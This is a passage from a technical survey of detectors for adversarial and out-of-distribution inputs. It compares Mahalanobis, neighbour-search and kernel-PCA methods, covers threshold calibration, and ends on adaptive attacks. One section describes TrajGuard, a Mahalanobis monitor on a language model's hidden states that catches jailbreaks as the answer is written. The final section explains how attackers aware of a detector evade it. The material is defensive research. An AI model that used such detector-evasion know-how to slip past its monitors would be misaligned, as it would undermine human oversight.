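Almost all the detection performance comes from components that are nearly useless for classification. Clean images hardly vary along these components, but SVHN and FGSM images do. Euclidean distance largely misses this variation because the variation is small in absolute terms. Mahalanobis distance divides each squared component by its variance, so a component with a variance of 0.01 counts 100 times as much as one with a variance of 1.

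This also suggests why the score works against attackers who do not know about it. They only want a wrong label, so they have no reason to keep the image normal in directions that hardly affect the label. An informed attacker does, and in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026), such an attacker evaded a Mahalanobis detector that had flagged every image from an uninformed one. That test was unusual, with large, visible changes to the images.

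If class information contributes so little, a detector might not need it. Kamoi and Kobayashi therefore tried a "marginal" version with one mean and one covariance for the whole training set. They compared it with the original Mahalanobis detector and with LID, the score based on how an input's neighbours are spaced. All three used logistic regression to combine scores from several layers, and both Mahalanobis versions used the pixel change.

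The table gives AUCs for a ResNet. The first figure in each cell comes from a regression trained on the attack in question, and the second from one trained only on FGSM:

| Dataset | Score | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 0.966, 0.940 | 0.885, 0.736 | 0.830, 0.781 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis, by class | 0.996, 0.990 | 0.914, 0.806 | 0.959, 0.943 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis, marginal | 0.996, 0.995 | 0.910, 0.862 | 0.958, 0.955 |
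| CIFAR-100 | LID | 0.970, 0.598 | 0.718, 0.651 | 0.784, 0.762 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis, by class | 0.967, 0.964 | 0.853, 0.819 | 0.920, 0.910 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis, marginal | 0.977, 0.971 | 0.735, 0.698 | 0.904, 0.875 |
| SVHN | LID | 0.906, 0.822 | 0.922, 0.685 | 0.883, 0.751 |
| SVHN | Mahalanobis, by class | 0.971, 0.958 | 0.957, 0.739 | 0.922, 0.879 |
| SVHN | Mahalanobis, marginal | 0.972, 0.953 | 0.952, 0.702 | 0.919, 0.862 |

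On unseen attacks, both Mahalanobis versions beat LID in all nine comparisons. Between familiar and unseen attacks, LID fell by 0.126 on average, while each Mahalanobis version fell by only 0.050. The exception was DeepFool, on which the by-class version fell from 0.957 to 0.739 on SVHN when the regression had been trained only on FGSM. Even this score therefore does not generalise reliably to attacks that make very small changes.

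Ignoring the classes usually made little difference. The largest loss was on DeepFool images from CIFAR-100, where the AUC fell from 0.853 to 0.735. One possible reason is that the marginal covariance includes the differences between class means, which can hide unusual movement in up to 99 directions with 100 classes but only 9 with 10. That can't be the whole explanation, because on another network, DenseNet, the AUC fell only from 0.776 to 0.769 in the same comparison.

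These results don't show that a statistical summary beats an exact neighbour search, because Kamoi and Kobayashi may have run the LID detector as published, with neighbours taken only from random batches of 100 images.

### Replacing a comparison with every stored activation

*Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and colleagues, 2020), a study with the carmaker Hyundai, comes closer to measuring what the summary saves. The researchers studied a network that assigns each pixel of a road scene to a class such as "lane" or "vehicle". They wanted to find images unlike the training data, so that staff could label those by hand and skip the rest. The inputs were ordinary driving footage, not adversarial examples.

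Their existing score, likelihood-based surprise adequacy, compares a pixel's activations $a$ with every stored activation vector $a_i$ of the same class:

$$\text{LSA}(a) = -\ln\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(a - a_i)\Bigr),$$

where the Gaussian function $K$ is largest when the two vectors are close. Like a neighbour search, this takes longer as the stored set grows. Kim and colleagues replaced the sum with the Mahalanobis distance to the class mean. They fitted a separate covariance for each class, which was feasible because they had sampled 10,000 activation vectors per class.

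The old score processed about 249 pixels per second and the new one 54,980, or 221 times as many. At those speeds, scoring every pixel of one 512-by-336 output would take about 11.5 minutes with the old score and 3 seconds with the new one. In practice they sampled up to 1,000 pixels per class. The old score was already a shortcut, since it used only 10,000 vectors per class, a small fraction of the available pixels.

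The two scores put the images in almost the same order, with a rank correlation above 0.98 for every class. For road surfaces, they were also about equally good at predicting where the network would do badly. The rank correlation between surprise and segmentation quality, which should be strongly negative, was −0.715 with the old score and −0.718 with the new one. For vehicles, it weakened from −0.639 to −0.556. Vehicles vary more in appearance than road surfaces, so a single Gaussian may describe them less well, though Kim and colleagues did not test this.

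### When a single Gaussian fails

Suppose a class's representations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. The mean is at the centre, and the variance is 0.5 in every direction, so every real example has a Mahalanobis distance of $\sqrt{1/0.5} = 1.41$. An input at the centre resembles none of these examples, but its distance is 0, so it passes as normal. A neighbour search would flag it, because its nearest real example is 1 away, far more than the gaps between real examples on a densely filled circle.

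Whitening does not solve the problem because it rescales the data without changing their basic shape. A class with several clusters causes the same difficulty as it does for centroids. Neighbour distances don't depend on an assumed shape. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) points out that an input's $k$ nearest neighbours tend to be far away where the data are sparse and close where they are dense.

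In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) examined why the Mahalanobis score detects out-of-distribution images well with some ImageNet models and badly with others. With the threshold set to accept 95% of clean images, the score missed 31.3% of out-of-distribution images with one vision transformer but 58.2% with SwinV2, even though SwinV2 is the more accurate classifier.

Vector length explained much of the difference. If each class were Gaussian, vectors with about a thousand features would all have nearly the same length within a class. SwinV2's vectors varied far more in length, both within and between classes. Longer vectors got larger distances, whether or not the image was unfamiliar. This is a serious weakness, because some obviously abnormal images, such as a plain black rectangle, activate the network only weakly and produce short vectors.

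The classes also differed in spread. Müller and Hein measured how far each class's variance departs from the shared covariance, with 0 meaning a perfect match. SwinV2 scored 0.26 and the better-behaved transformer 0.05. Rescaling every vector to length 1 before computing the means and covariance lowered SwinV2's score to 0.12. In tests on 44 ImageNet models, this rescaling consistently improved detection. It adds almost no computation, so it is worth trying, although the tests did not include attacks.

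Other researchers keep the Gaussian model but use more of its output. *MahaVar* (2026), for example, uses the variation among an input's distances to all the class means instead of only the smallest distance.

The choice between a Gaussian and neighbours can matter a great deal or hardly at all. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports average AUCs over four collections of unfamiliar photographs. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score reached 0.555 and the neighbour distance 0.850. With a vision transformer, the Mahalanobis score did better, at 0.907 against 0.867.

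The gap on ResNet-50 makes the Gaussian look weaker than it is, because the neighbour method rescales vectors to length 1 and the original Mahalanobis score does not. When both methods used rescaled vectors on a ResNet-50 with contrastive training, their AUCs were 0.903 and 0.909. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) also found almost no difference on surveillance video, where a single Gaussian scored 0.704 and neighbours 0.707. Both fell to chance when the video came from a different dataset, and a better distance measure will not help if the representation does not separate normal from abnormal inputs.

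### Kernel PCA

Kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA) can follow curved shapes without storing the training set. It builds on ordinary PCA, which a detector can use to project an input onto the top $q$ principal components of the training data. The detector then measures how much of the input is left over. This reconstruction error should be small for inputs like the training data.

On its own, this works badly. With ResNet-50, Fang and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.575, barely above chance. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 raised it to 0.839. To improve on that, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in the conference version of *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, borrowed the other ingredient of the neighbour method, the distance between vectors. They used the Gaussian kernel, the same function of distance that the SVMs in Neural Reject apply to their support vectors:

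$$k(a,b) = e^{-\gamma\lVert a-b\rVert_2^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, two vectors of length 1 have a kernel value of 0.97 if they are 10 degrees apart and 0.14 if they are at right angles.

Kernel PCA treats these values as dot products between longer vectors $\Phi(a)$ and $\Phi(b)$ and finds the principal components of those vectors. The reconstruction error can then substitute for the distance to the nearest training example. An input far from all the training data has a kernel value near 0 with every training example, so its $\Phi$ is almost at right angles to all of theirs. No combination of their vectors can reproduce it, which makes the error large. An input close to a training example has nearly the same $\Phi$ as that example, so its error is small, provided the components that the detector keeps describe that example well.

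The exact calculation requires the kernel value of every pair of training examples, which is 1.6 trillion values for ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images. Fang and colleagues avoid this calculation by using an explicit formula for $\Phi$, so that the dot product of two mapped examples approximates their kernel value. They tested two such formulas.

Random Fourier features use $M$ random waves:

$$\Phi_i(z) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{M}}\,\cos(\omega_i^{\top} z + u_i), \qquad i = 1,\dots,M.$$

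The entries of $\omega_i$ come from a normal distribution with variance $2\gamma$, and $u_i$ is a random angle between 0 and $2\pi$. Multiplying the waves for $a$ and $b$ gives

$$2\cos(\omega^{\top}a+u)\cos(\omega^{\top}b+u) = \cos\bigl(\omega^{\top}(a-b)\bigr) + \cos\bigl(\omega^{\top}(a+b)+2u\bigr).$$

The last term averages to zero over all angles $u$, and the other term averages over $\omega$ to the kernel, $e^{-\gamma\lVert a-b\rVert^2}$. With enough waves, the dot product $\Phi(a)^{\top}\Phi(b)$ comes close to this average.

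The Nyström method uses $M$ training examples as landmarks $\tilde z_1, \dots, \tilde z_M$:

$$\Phi(z) = \tilde\Lambda^{-1/2}\,\tilde U^{\top}\bigl[k(z,\tilde z_1),\dots,k(z,\tilde z_M)\bigr]^{\top},$$

where $\tilde U$ and $\tilde\Lambda$ come from splitting the landmarks' own kernel matrix into its principal directions. The list in brackets is essentially a pivoted embedding, with a kernel value in place of each distance, and the matrices in front of it act like the whitening transform. So this version does keep some stored examples, but only 2,048 of them in the tests.

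Whichever formula the engineer picks, the procedure is the same:

1. Rescale every training representation to length 1 and apply $\Phi$.
2. Compute the mean $\mu_\Phi$ and covariance of the results, and store the top $q$ principal directions as the columns of a matrix $U_q$.
3. For a new input, rescale its representation to length 1, apply $\Phi$ and subtract $\mu_\Phi$ to get a vector $v$.
4. Compute the error $\lVert U_q U_q^{\top} v - v\rVert_2$ and flag the input if it exceeds a threshold.

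The table shows the cost per image on ImageNet, excluding the network's own work, along with average detection results for the ResNet-50. The threshold again accepts 95% of clean images:

| Method | Time | Storage | Unfamiliar images flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour search | 15.59 ms | about 20 GiB | 46.0% | 0.850 |
| Kernel PCA, Fourier | 0.464 ms | 93 MiB | 51.4% | 0.875 |
| Kernel PCA, Nyström | 0.212 ms | 83 MiB | 61.9% | 0.910 |

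The Nyström version was 74 times as fast as the nearest-neighbour search, used about 1/250 of the storage and detected more out-of-distribution photographs. Fang and colleagues did not test kernel PCA on adversarial examples, so its value against attacks is unknown.

Kernel PCA may not detect attacks such as PGD well, because much of the evidence of these attacks lies in the earlier layers, where kernel PCA performs worse. In ResNet-50, the Nyström version's AUC fell to 0.805 one stage before the end and to about 0.68 in the first two stages.

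The comparison of time and memory also somewhat overstates kernel PCA's advantage. The 1,281,167 vectors of 2,048 numbers fill 19.5 GiB at eight bytes per number, and four bytes would halve that. More importantly, Sun, Ming and colleagues lost almost no accuracy when they searched a random 1% of the same training set. If time and memory scale in proportion, such a search would need about 0.16 milliseconds and 200 MiB, making it as fast as kernel PCA with only about twice the memory. The better argument for kernel PCA is that it detected more, at least with ResNet-50. With the vision transformer, the Nyström version reached an AUC of 0.889, above the neighbour search but below the plain Mahalanobis score.

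Kernel PCA also needs careful tuning. If $\gamma$ is too large, every pair of points looks unrelated, and if it is too small, the method behaves like ordinary PCA. The Nyström version is particularly sensitive to $\gamma$ and to the choice of landmarks. Fang and colleagues used the training images on which the network was least confident as landmarks, which gave the AUC of 0.910. Random landmarks gave 0.872, and the images on which the network was most confident gave 0.838.

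### Gaussians on a language model's hidden states

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) applies the Mahalanobis distance to language models as they write an answer. An attacker can disguise the purpose of a jailbreak prompt, but Liu and colleagues found that once the model starts to give harmful instructions, its internal representations drift towards those of openly malicious requests.

They fit one Gaussian to 8,000 benign instructions and another to 10,000 malicious ones, at each of eight layers. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of each covariance matrix keeps its inverse stable. For every new token, the detector computes

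$$r = d_{\text{benign}} - d_{\text{malicious}},$$

the same kind of contrast that MCD draws on the prompt alone. It smooths $r$ over recent tokens and averages it over the layers. If the result stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses, and a language model judges whether the text so far is harmful. In the main tests, the protected model acted as its own judge.

Across 12 types of jailbreak and four open models, the defence cut the share of attacks that succeeded from about 65% to about 5%. Liu and colleagues describe this as a 95% defence rate, which is a less fair summary because the models already resisted about 35% of the attacks with no defence.

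Much of the system's low false-positive rate is due to the judge. On harmless prompts to the Vicuna model, the complete system raised the false-positive rate by 1.0 percentage point, while the Gaussians alone raised it by 18.4. The judge also causes nearly all the delay. Monitoring alone added 0.8 milliseconds to an answer of up to 128 tokens, compared with 190 milliseconds for the complete system. Calling the judge every 40 tokens without monitoring added 750 milliseconds, so the Gaussians are useful mainly for deciding quickly when to call it.

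## Setting the threshold and choosing a method by accuracy and cost

Each shortcut so far used its own network, images and hardware, so their costs are hard to compare. We can compare them by working out each cost for the same design. This design uses ResNet-50 and ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images, and averages each feature over all positions at the end of each of the network's 16 blocks. Each image then gives 3 vectors of 256 numbers, 4 of 512, 6 of 1,024 and 3 of 2,048, or 15,104 numbers in total.

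### One network, every method

Exhaustive search at all 16 blocks takes 1,281,167 × 15,104 multiply-adds for each new image, or about 19 billion. ResNet-50's own layers use a total of about 4 billion multiplications for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so the exact detector does about five times as much arithmetic as the network it protects. The reference set fills 77 GB at four bytes per number.

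With 1,000 pivots per block, computing the distances takes about 15 million multiply-adds, or 0.4% of one forward pass (one run of an image through the network), and 60 MB of memory. An LSTM with 0.4 million weights that processes the 16 blocks in turn adds roughly 6 million multiply-adds.

In the table, arithmetic and storage are calculations except where marked, and times are measurements that Sun, Ming and colleagues or Fang and colleagues published:

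| Method | Blocks used | Multiply-adds per image | Storage | Measured time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 itself | – | 4 billion | 102 MB | 7.0 ms (Sun) |
| Exhaustive search | All 16 | 19 billion | 77 GB | – |
| Exhaustive search | Last | 2.6 billion | 10.5 GB | 3.3 ms (Sun), 15.6 ms (Fang) |
| Cluster index | Last | 28 million | 10.5 GB | – |
| Search of a random 1% | Last | 26 million | 105 MB | Too short to show (Sun) |
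| 1,000 pivots per block | All 16 | 15 million | 60 MB | – |
| Mahalanobis distance | All 16 | 35 million | 141 MB | – |
| Mahalanobis distance | Last | 6 million | 25 MB | – |
| Kernel PCA, Nyström | Last | 8 to 13 million | 87 MB (measured) | 0.2 ms (Fang) |

The index row assumes 1,000 equal clusters, of which the search examines 10. The Mahalanobis rows assume one covariance matrix per block, shared by all 1,000 classes, and leave out the pixel change that Lee and colleagues add. They also assume that the engineer whitens the class means in advance and that the detector whitens each new input once before measuring Euclidean distances to those means. Multiplying by the inverse covariance separately for each class would take 4.2 billion multiply-adds at the last block alone, about as many as running the whole network.

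The cluster index and every method below it each need less than 1% of the network's arithmetic. Apart from the index's storage, their resource needs hardly differ, so the choice should depend on accuracy. Nobody seems to have measured the accuracy of all these methods on the same network with the same attacks, but an engineer can do so fairly easily because they can all share a single forward pass per image.

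The number of multiply-adds is only a rough guide to running time. In FADER, removing 98.8% of one detector's stored points made it only 1.3 times as fast. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) measured 141 milliseconds per small CIFAR-10 image for a Mahalanobis detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, while Kim and colleagues' Mahalanobis score took about 0.02 milliseconds per activation vector. The two tests timed different work, but a gap that large suggests most of the 141 milliseconds was spent on something other than computing distances.

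Exhaustive search also has to read the reference set from memory, which takes 77 milliseconds for the full 16-block set on a processor that reads a terabyte per second. The processor can compare a whole batch of images during one read, so exhaustive search suits a service that processes images in batches better than one that must answer each request immediately.

### Setting the threshold with clean images

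An engineer should set the threshold with clean images that were not used in training and are not in the reference set. A training image is its own nearest neighbour, at distance 0, so its score is unrealistically low. Means and covariances also fit the images they were computed from better than they fit new ones. A threshold set on training images will therefore be too strict, and the detector will raise more false alarms than planned.

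Suppose the target is a false-positive rate of 1%. The engineer scores 1,000 held-out images, sorts the scores, and puts the threshold just below the tenth highest, so that ten images exceed it. Those 1,000 images are only a sample, however. If the true rate is $p$ and the sample has $n$ images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{1000}} \approx 0.003,$$

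or about 0.3 percentage points. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%.

The relative error in the measured false-alarm rate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of false alarms in the sample. Ten false alarms give an error of about 32%, and 100 give 10%. Measuring a 1% rate with a 10% error therefore takes about 10,000 clean images, and a 0.1% rate takes about 100,000. With only 1,000 images, the threshold for a 0.1% rate would depend on a single image.

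If exceeding the target would be worse than missing some attacks, the engineer can raise the threshold. Setting it at the fifth-highest of 1,000 scores, so that only four images exceed it, gives about 97% confidence that the true rate is no more than 1%.

These calculations assume that future clean images resemble the calibration images. If they don't, more calibration data will not help, as SALLIE's false alarms on data from other sources showed. The false-alarm rate can also be much higher for some classes than it is overall. For example, a detector that flags 1% of all clean images might flag 10% of clean fox photographs, and a wildlife service would find it much worse than the overall rate suggests. Checking each class separately takes far more data, and ImageNet's standard validation set has only 50 images per class.

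Combining tests can also raise the false-positive rate. If a detector flags an image whenever either of two tests does, and each test wrongly flags 5% of clean images, the combined rate is between 5% and 10%, depending on how often the tests flag the same images. The engineer should measure the false-positive rate of the final decision rather than that of each test.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a detector flags 95% of attacks and 5% of clean inputs. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 inputs include 100 attacks and 99,900 clean inputs. The detector flags 95 of the attacks and 4,995 of the clean inputs, so only 1.9% of the flagged inputs (95 of 5,090) are attacks.

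In general, if $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, $t$ the true-positive rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{t\pi}{t\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

With $t$ fixed at 95%, it depends heavily on the other two:

| False-positive rate | Half of inputs are attacks | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 16% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 99% | 49% | 8.7% |
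| 0.1% | 99.9% | 91% | 49% |

Most papers test on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, as in the first column. Precision and F1 from these tests are of little use for predicting performance in a service where attacks are rare. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, the false-positive rate has to be about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real, and confirming a rate that low takes around 100,000 clean images.

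The AUC does not depend on how common attacks are, so it is convenient for comparing papers, but it can obscure this problem. For example, detector A might score 80% of attacks higher than every clean image and the other 20% just like clean images, while detector B scores every attack above the lower 90% of clean images but below the top 10%. Both have an AUC of 0.90, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, A catches about 80% of attacks and B catches none.

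B could still be useful as a first filter that passes flagged inputs to a slower, more accurate check. Sending a little over 10% of traffic to that check may be acceptable. TrajGuard uses this kind of second check, with a language model judging the suspicious answers. The detector needs a much stricter threshold if a flag means refusing the user.

An operator can compare thresholds by estimating how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose one setting catches 95% of attacks with 5% false positives, and a stricter one catches 70% with 0.1%. Over 100,000 inputs with 100 attacks, the stricter setting misses 25 more attacks and avoids 4,895 false alarms. It is the better choice unless a missed attack does more than about 196 times as much harm as a false alarm. A ratio that high might be reasonable for a face-recognition door lock but far too high for a photo-sorting app.

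### Distance detectors in 2026 comparisons

Two papers from 2026 test distance detectors against newer methods, with mixed results for the Mahalanobis distance.

*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, from July, builds its own version using features from a ResNet. It shortens them with a random projection, which makes the covariance matrices smaller and more stable. To limit the influence of bad training examples, it then estimates each class's mean and covariance with a method based on the minimum covariance determinant, which uses only the subset of a given size with the smallest overall spread. For example, the ordinary mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 is 22, but the mean of the tightest four values, 1 to 4, is 2.5.

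This detector computes each class's covariance as the entry-by-entry product of a matrix shared by all classes and a matrix specific to that class, whereas Lee and colleagues' detector uses the same covariance for every class. The score is the distance to the nearest class, and a simple classifier trained on clean and adversarial scores decides whether an example is adversarial. A second version discards individual suspicious features instead of whole examples.

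This framework matched or beat LID and the standard Mahalanobis detector in the easier tests, such as FGSM and BIM on CIFAR-10. It did worse than the standard Mahalanobis detector in harder ones, such as CW and DeepFool on CIFAR-100. The paper suggests that estimating so many covariances together may have been unstable, which is plausible with only 500 training images per class. The random projection may also have hurt accuracy, because it mixes directions of large variance with directions where clean images hardly vary, and Kamoi and Kobayashi found most of the evidence in the low-variance directions.

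In October, Kaul and colleagues proposed a detector that looks for neighbours in two spaces, the network's representation and the image itself with each pixel value rounded to an adjacent prime number. With two decimal places, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, and a secret bit determines whether it is rounded to 0.37 or 0.41. In each space, the detector finds the 8 nearest neighbours and uses 3 cluster centres. It compares the two spaces with the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which measures how well the distances within one group of points can match those within another, even when the groups lie in different spaces. An SVM uses six such comparisons to classify the input.

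On ImageNet with a ResNet-18, the accuracies were as follows. Guessing would give 50%.

| Attack | Gromov-Wasserstein | Multiple perturbation | Feature squeezing | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 95.6% | 94.9% | 68.9% | 50.0% |
| Square (random search, no gradients) | 96.7% | 89.6% | 84.2% | 50.0% |
| Patch (a visible square) | 96.2% | 88.2% | 73.7% | 50.0% |
| AdvAD (very small changes) | 97.6% | 95.4% | 55.9% | 50.0% |

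The Mahalanobis detector scored 50% because it flagged every image, giving a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1.00, although Kaul and colleagues list a threshold setting meant to give 15% false positives. A better threshold would not have made it useful, since its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.55 on the six attacks tested. Rescaling the vectors to length 1, which helped Müller and Hein detect unfamiliar photographs, might have helped, but Kaul and colleagues do not report trying it. The result also depends on the network, since on CIFAR-10 the same detector reached 92% accuracy against PGD with a ResNet-18 but 50% with a vision transformer.

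Some of the comparison figures are inconsistent. For PGD on ImageNet, MagNet, which checks how well an autoencoder can reconstruct an image, has a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 1.00 but an AUC of 0.68. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, that precision and recall mean that one threshold caught every attack while flagging about 9% of clean images, so the AUC cannot be below about 0.9. The paper's low scores for older detectors are therefore weak evidence against them.

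The new detector's results also give reasons for caution. Using 10 neighbours instead of 8 lowered its accuracy from 97.9% to 86.2%, and using 12 raised it again to 92.6%. If the method worked for the stated reasons, its accuracy should not vary so erratically. Replacing the primes with evenly spaced values cut accuracy from 0.94 to 0.62. This is also hard to explain, because the second space is almost the same as the original pixels when four decimal places are used. The largest gap between primes is then 36, so rounding moves a pixel by less than one of its 255 brightness steps.

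The "provable" in the title is also conditional, because the main theorem gives a minimum gap between clean and adversarial images that can be zero.

The detector is slow, taking 120 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 picture. A 224-by-224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so an exhaustive search of ImageNet's training set in the second space would take 193 billion multiply-adds, ten times as many as the 16-block search. The detector's false-positive rate on ImageNet, calculated from precision and recall, ranges from near zero to about 6% depending on the attack. At a 6% rate, if one input in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct.

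Neither paper tested DkNN or distances to pivots. The case for those methods still depends mostly on the older experiments.

### Detectors that store no training data

A detector can also compare an input with neighbours generated from that input, instead of with training images. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents BEYOND, which creates 50 altered copies of each input by flipping it, cropping it, shifting its colours or turning it grey, and compares the input with them.

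The comparison uses a second network with self-supervised training, which means that it learned from images without class labels. Its training rewarded it for giving similar representations to different copies of the same image. He and colleagues reason that an attack can push one image's representation into the wrong region but will struggle to take all the copies along. BEYOND runs two tests:

- Label consistency counts the copies to which the second network assigns the same class as the protected classifier gave the original. A small classification layer on top of the second network supplies these labels.
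- Representation similarity counts the copies whose cosine similarity to the original is high enough.

If either count is too low, the detector flags the image. For example, the second network might label 46 of 50 copies of an ordinary bus photograph "bus". If an attack has made the classifier label a panda "bus", the second network might give that label to only 15 of the 50 copies. He and colleagues set the thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate using only clean images, and the method needs no adversarial examples.

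The table gives AUCs from their tests. The protected networks were ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and DenseNet-121 on ImageNet:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | 0.512 | 0.521 | 0.780 | 0.689 |
| LID, trained on these attacks | 0.680 | 0.563 | 0.981 | 0.588 |
| Neighbourhood graph, trained on these attacks | 0.914 | 0.840 | 0.984 | 0.861 |
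| Neighbourhood graph, trained only on CW | 0.631 | 0.585 | 0.896 | – |
| BEYOND | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.963 | 0.955 |

BEYOND did far better on CIFAR-10 and against CW on ImageNet. Against PGD on ImageNet, LID and the neighbourhood graph did slightly better, but only after being trained on that attack. The DkNN and LID figures for CIFAR-10 match those of Abusnaina and colleagues almost exactly, so they are not independent evidence that DkNN performs near chance.

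Kaul and colleagues rebuilt BEYOND from its published description and got much worse results. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, they measured AUCs of 0.72 for PGD and 0.54 for Square, while He and colleagues report 0.99 for both attacks. The rebuilt version may contain mistakes, and the protected networks differed, but the gap is wide enough that an engineer should test BEYOND before relying on it. Kaul and colleagues left it out of their ImageNet tests because training a self-supervised model on ImageNet would take too much computation. He and colleagues had avoided that training by using a ready-made model.

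BEYOND needs more computation than exhaustive search but much less storage. On ImageNet its second network is a ResNet-50, so each input needs 51 forward passes, or about 200 billion multiply-adds. That is ten times as many as exhaustive search at all 16 blocks, but the detector stores a model of roughly 100 MB instead of 77 GB of vectors. Graphics processors handle such batches well, and He and colleagues measured 1.12 seconds for BEYOND against 9.22 for the neighbourhood graph. They also list 0.7 billion operations for BEYOND, which is too few for 51 passes even with small pictures and a ResNet-18, so the figure probably covers one pass. Using fewer copies would save time but reduce accuracy somewhat, since detection improved as the number rose to 50 and then levelled off.

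*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) looks for inconsistencies between the layers of the protected network itself, so it needs neither the reference set nor the extra copies. It assumes that an attack causes large changes at only a few layers. It needs clean data for calibration but no adversarial examples. In principle it should take much less computation than BEYOND, because its main information comes from a forward pass that the service runs anyway. Judging by the measurements of Pócoš and colleagues, the assumption fits CW images, which tend to change class late, better than PGD images, which can change over several layers.

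### When the model changes

Retraining or replacing the network means recomputing the pivots, class means, covariances and kernel maps, just as it means rebuilding a search index. Recomputing them is not much work. At 1,000 images per second, running ImageNet's training set through the new network takes 21 minutes. Finding all the medoids again adds about 12 trillion multiply-adds, which is 0.2% of what those forward passes take.

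Detectors with a trained second stage, such as an LSTM or a logistic regression, need more work when the protected network changes. The engineer has to attack the new network to make fresh training examples, and a 20-step PGD attack takes 20 forward and 20 backward passes per image. Every detector also needs a new threshold, which is the only change BEYOND needs because its second network does not depend on the protected one.

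In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) try to transfer a trained detector to a new network. The detector averages features from four stages of the network over positions and projects each stage's average to a 128-number vector. It links the four vectors in a graph according to their cosine similarity and passes information along the links. A small network then turns the result into a score. The detector stores no training images.

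When the network changes, the graph part and the final scoring network stay fixed. The engineer trains new projections for the new network, plus a small correction network $R_i$ for each stage. If $v_i^{\text{new}}$ and $v_i^{\text{old}}$ are the vectors that the new and old networks produce for the same image at stage $i$, the corrected vector is

$$\tilde v_i = v_i^{\text{new}} + 0.1 \tanh\bigl(R_i(v_i^{\text{new}}, v_i^{\text{old}})\bigr).$$

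Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, the correction can change each number by at most 0.1. The old network's vector gives the correction network an example of the input the detector is meant to receive.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three changes of network on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN: ResNet-18 to ResNet-34, the reverse, and ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones. The attacks targeted the classifier and the detector together. Overall, GraphRectify had a higher AUC than the same type of detector trained from scratch on the new network. Its advantage was largest when the two networks came from different families and when there was plenty of data. Training from scratch was competitive when there was very little data, although that is where reusing an old detector ought to help most.

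The method saves little training when moving a detector from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34. The engineer still has to train about 221,000 weights in the projections and correction networks, compared with about 224,000 for training the whole detector from scratch, and has to make adversarial examples against the new network.

The comparison may also favour GraphRectify. On CIFAR-10, both detectors trained for five rounds of at most 20 batches, each with 128 clean images, so they processed at most 12,800 clean images even when all 42,000 were available. The transferred parts had already trained for ten rounds on the old network. A detector trained from scratch for longer might have caught up.

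The larger drawback is that the old network must keep running, because the correction needs its vectors for every input. On standard-size photographs, ResNet-18 takes about six times as much arithmetic as MobileNetV2, so an operator who switched to save computation would lose the benefit. An operator willing to run both networks could simply flag images on which their predictions differ. This check needs no graph or projections and would be sensible to try first. Vashagh and Razavi-Far mention detectors of this kind but do not include one among their baselines.

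## Testing the detector against attackers who know about it

An attack that ignores the detector stops once it finds an altered image that changes the classifier's label, so the test measures whether that image also happens to look abnormal. An attacker who knows about the detector can keep searching for an adversarial example that also scores below the detector's threshold. A detector that flags 99% of PGD images may still miss many other adversarial examples, because PGD was run only to change the label, and an image with thousands of pixel values has a vast number of other altered versions within the same budget.

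### Ten detectors re-examined in 2017

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them, because the CW attack was stronger than the attacks in the original tests. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the detectors evaded all ten. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

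One of the ten detectors was a small network that examined the classifier's hidden layers. It caught 99% of CIFAR-10 images altered by FGSM, but only 81% of those altered by CW, while wrongly flagging 28% of clean images. An attacker who knew about the detector defeated it completely. Evading it raised the average $L_2$ change from 0.169 to 0.227, which was still invisible.

Another detector used kernel density, which sums a Gaussian function of the input's distance to each training image of the predicted class. Carlini and Wagner consider it effectively a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features. On CIFAR-10 it failed even against attacks that made no effort to evade it, because 80% of adversarial images scored as more typical than their originals. It did better on MNIST's handwritten digits, where it caught ordinary CW images and the informed attacker had to increase the average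 change from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice.

### DkNN's credibility score

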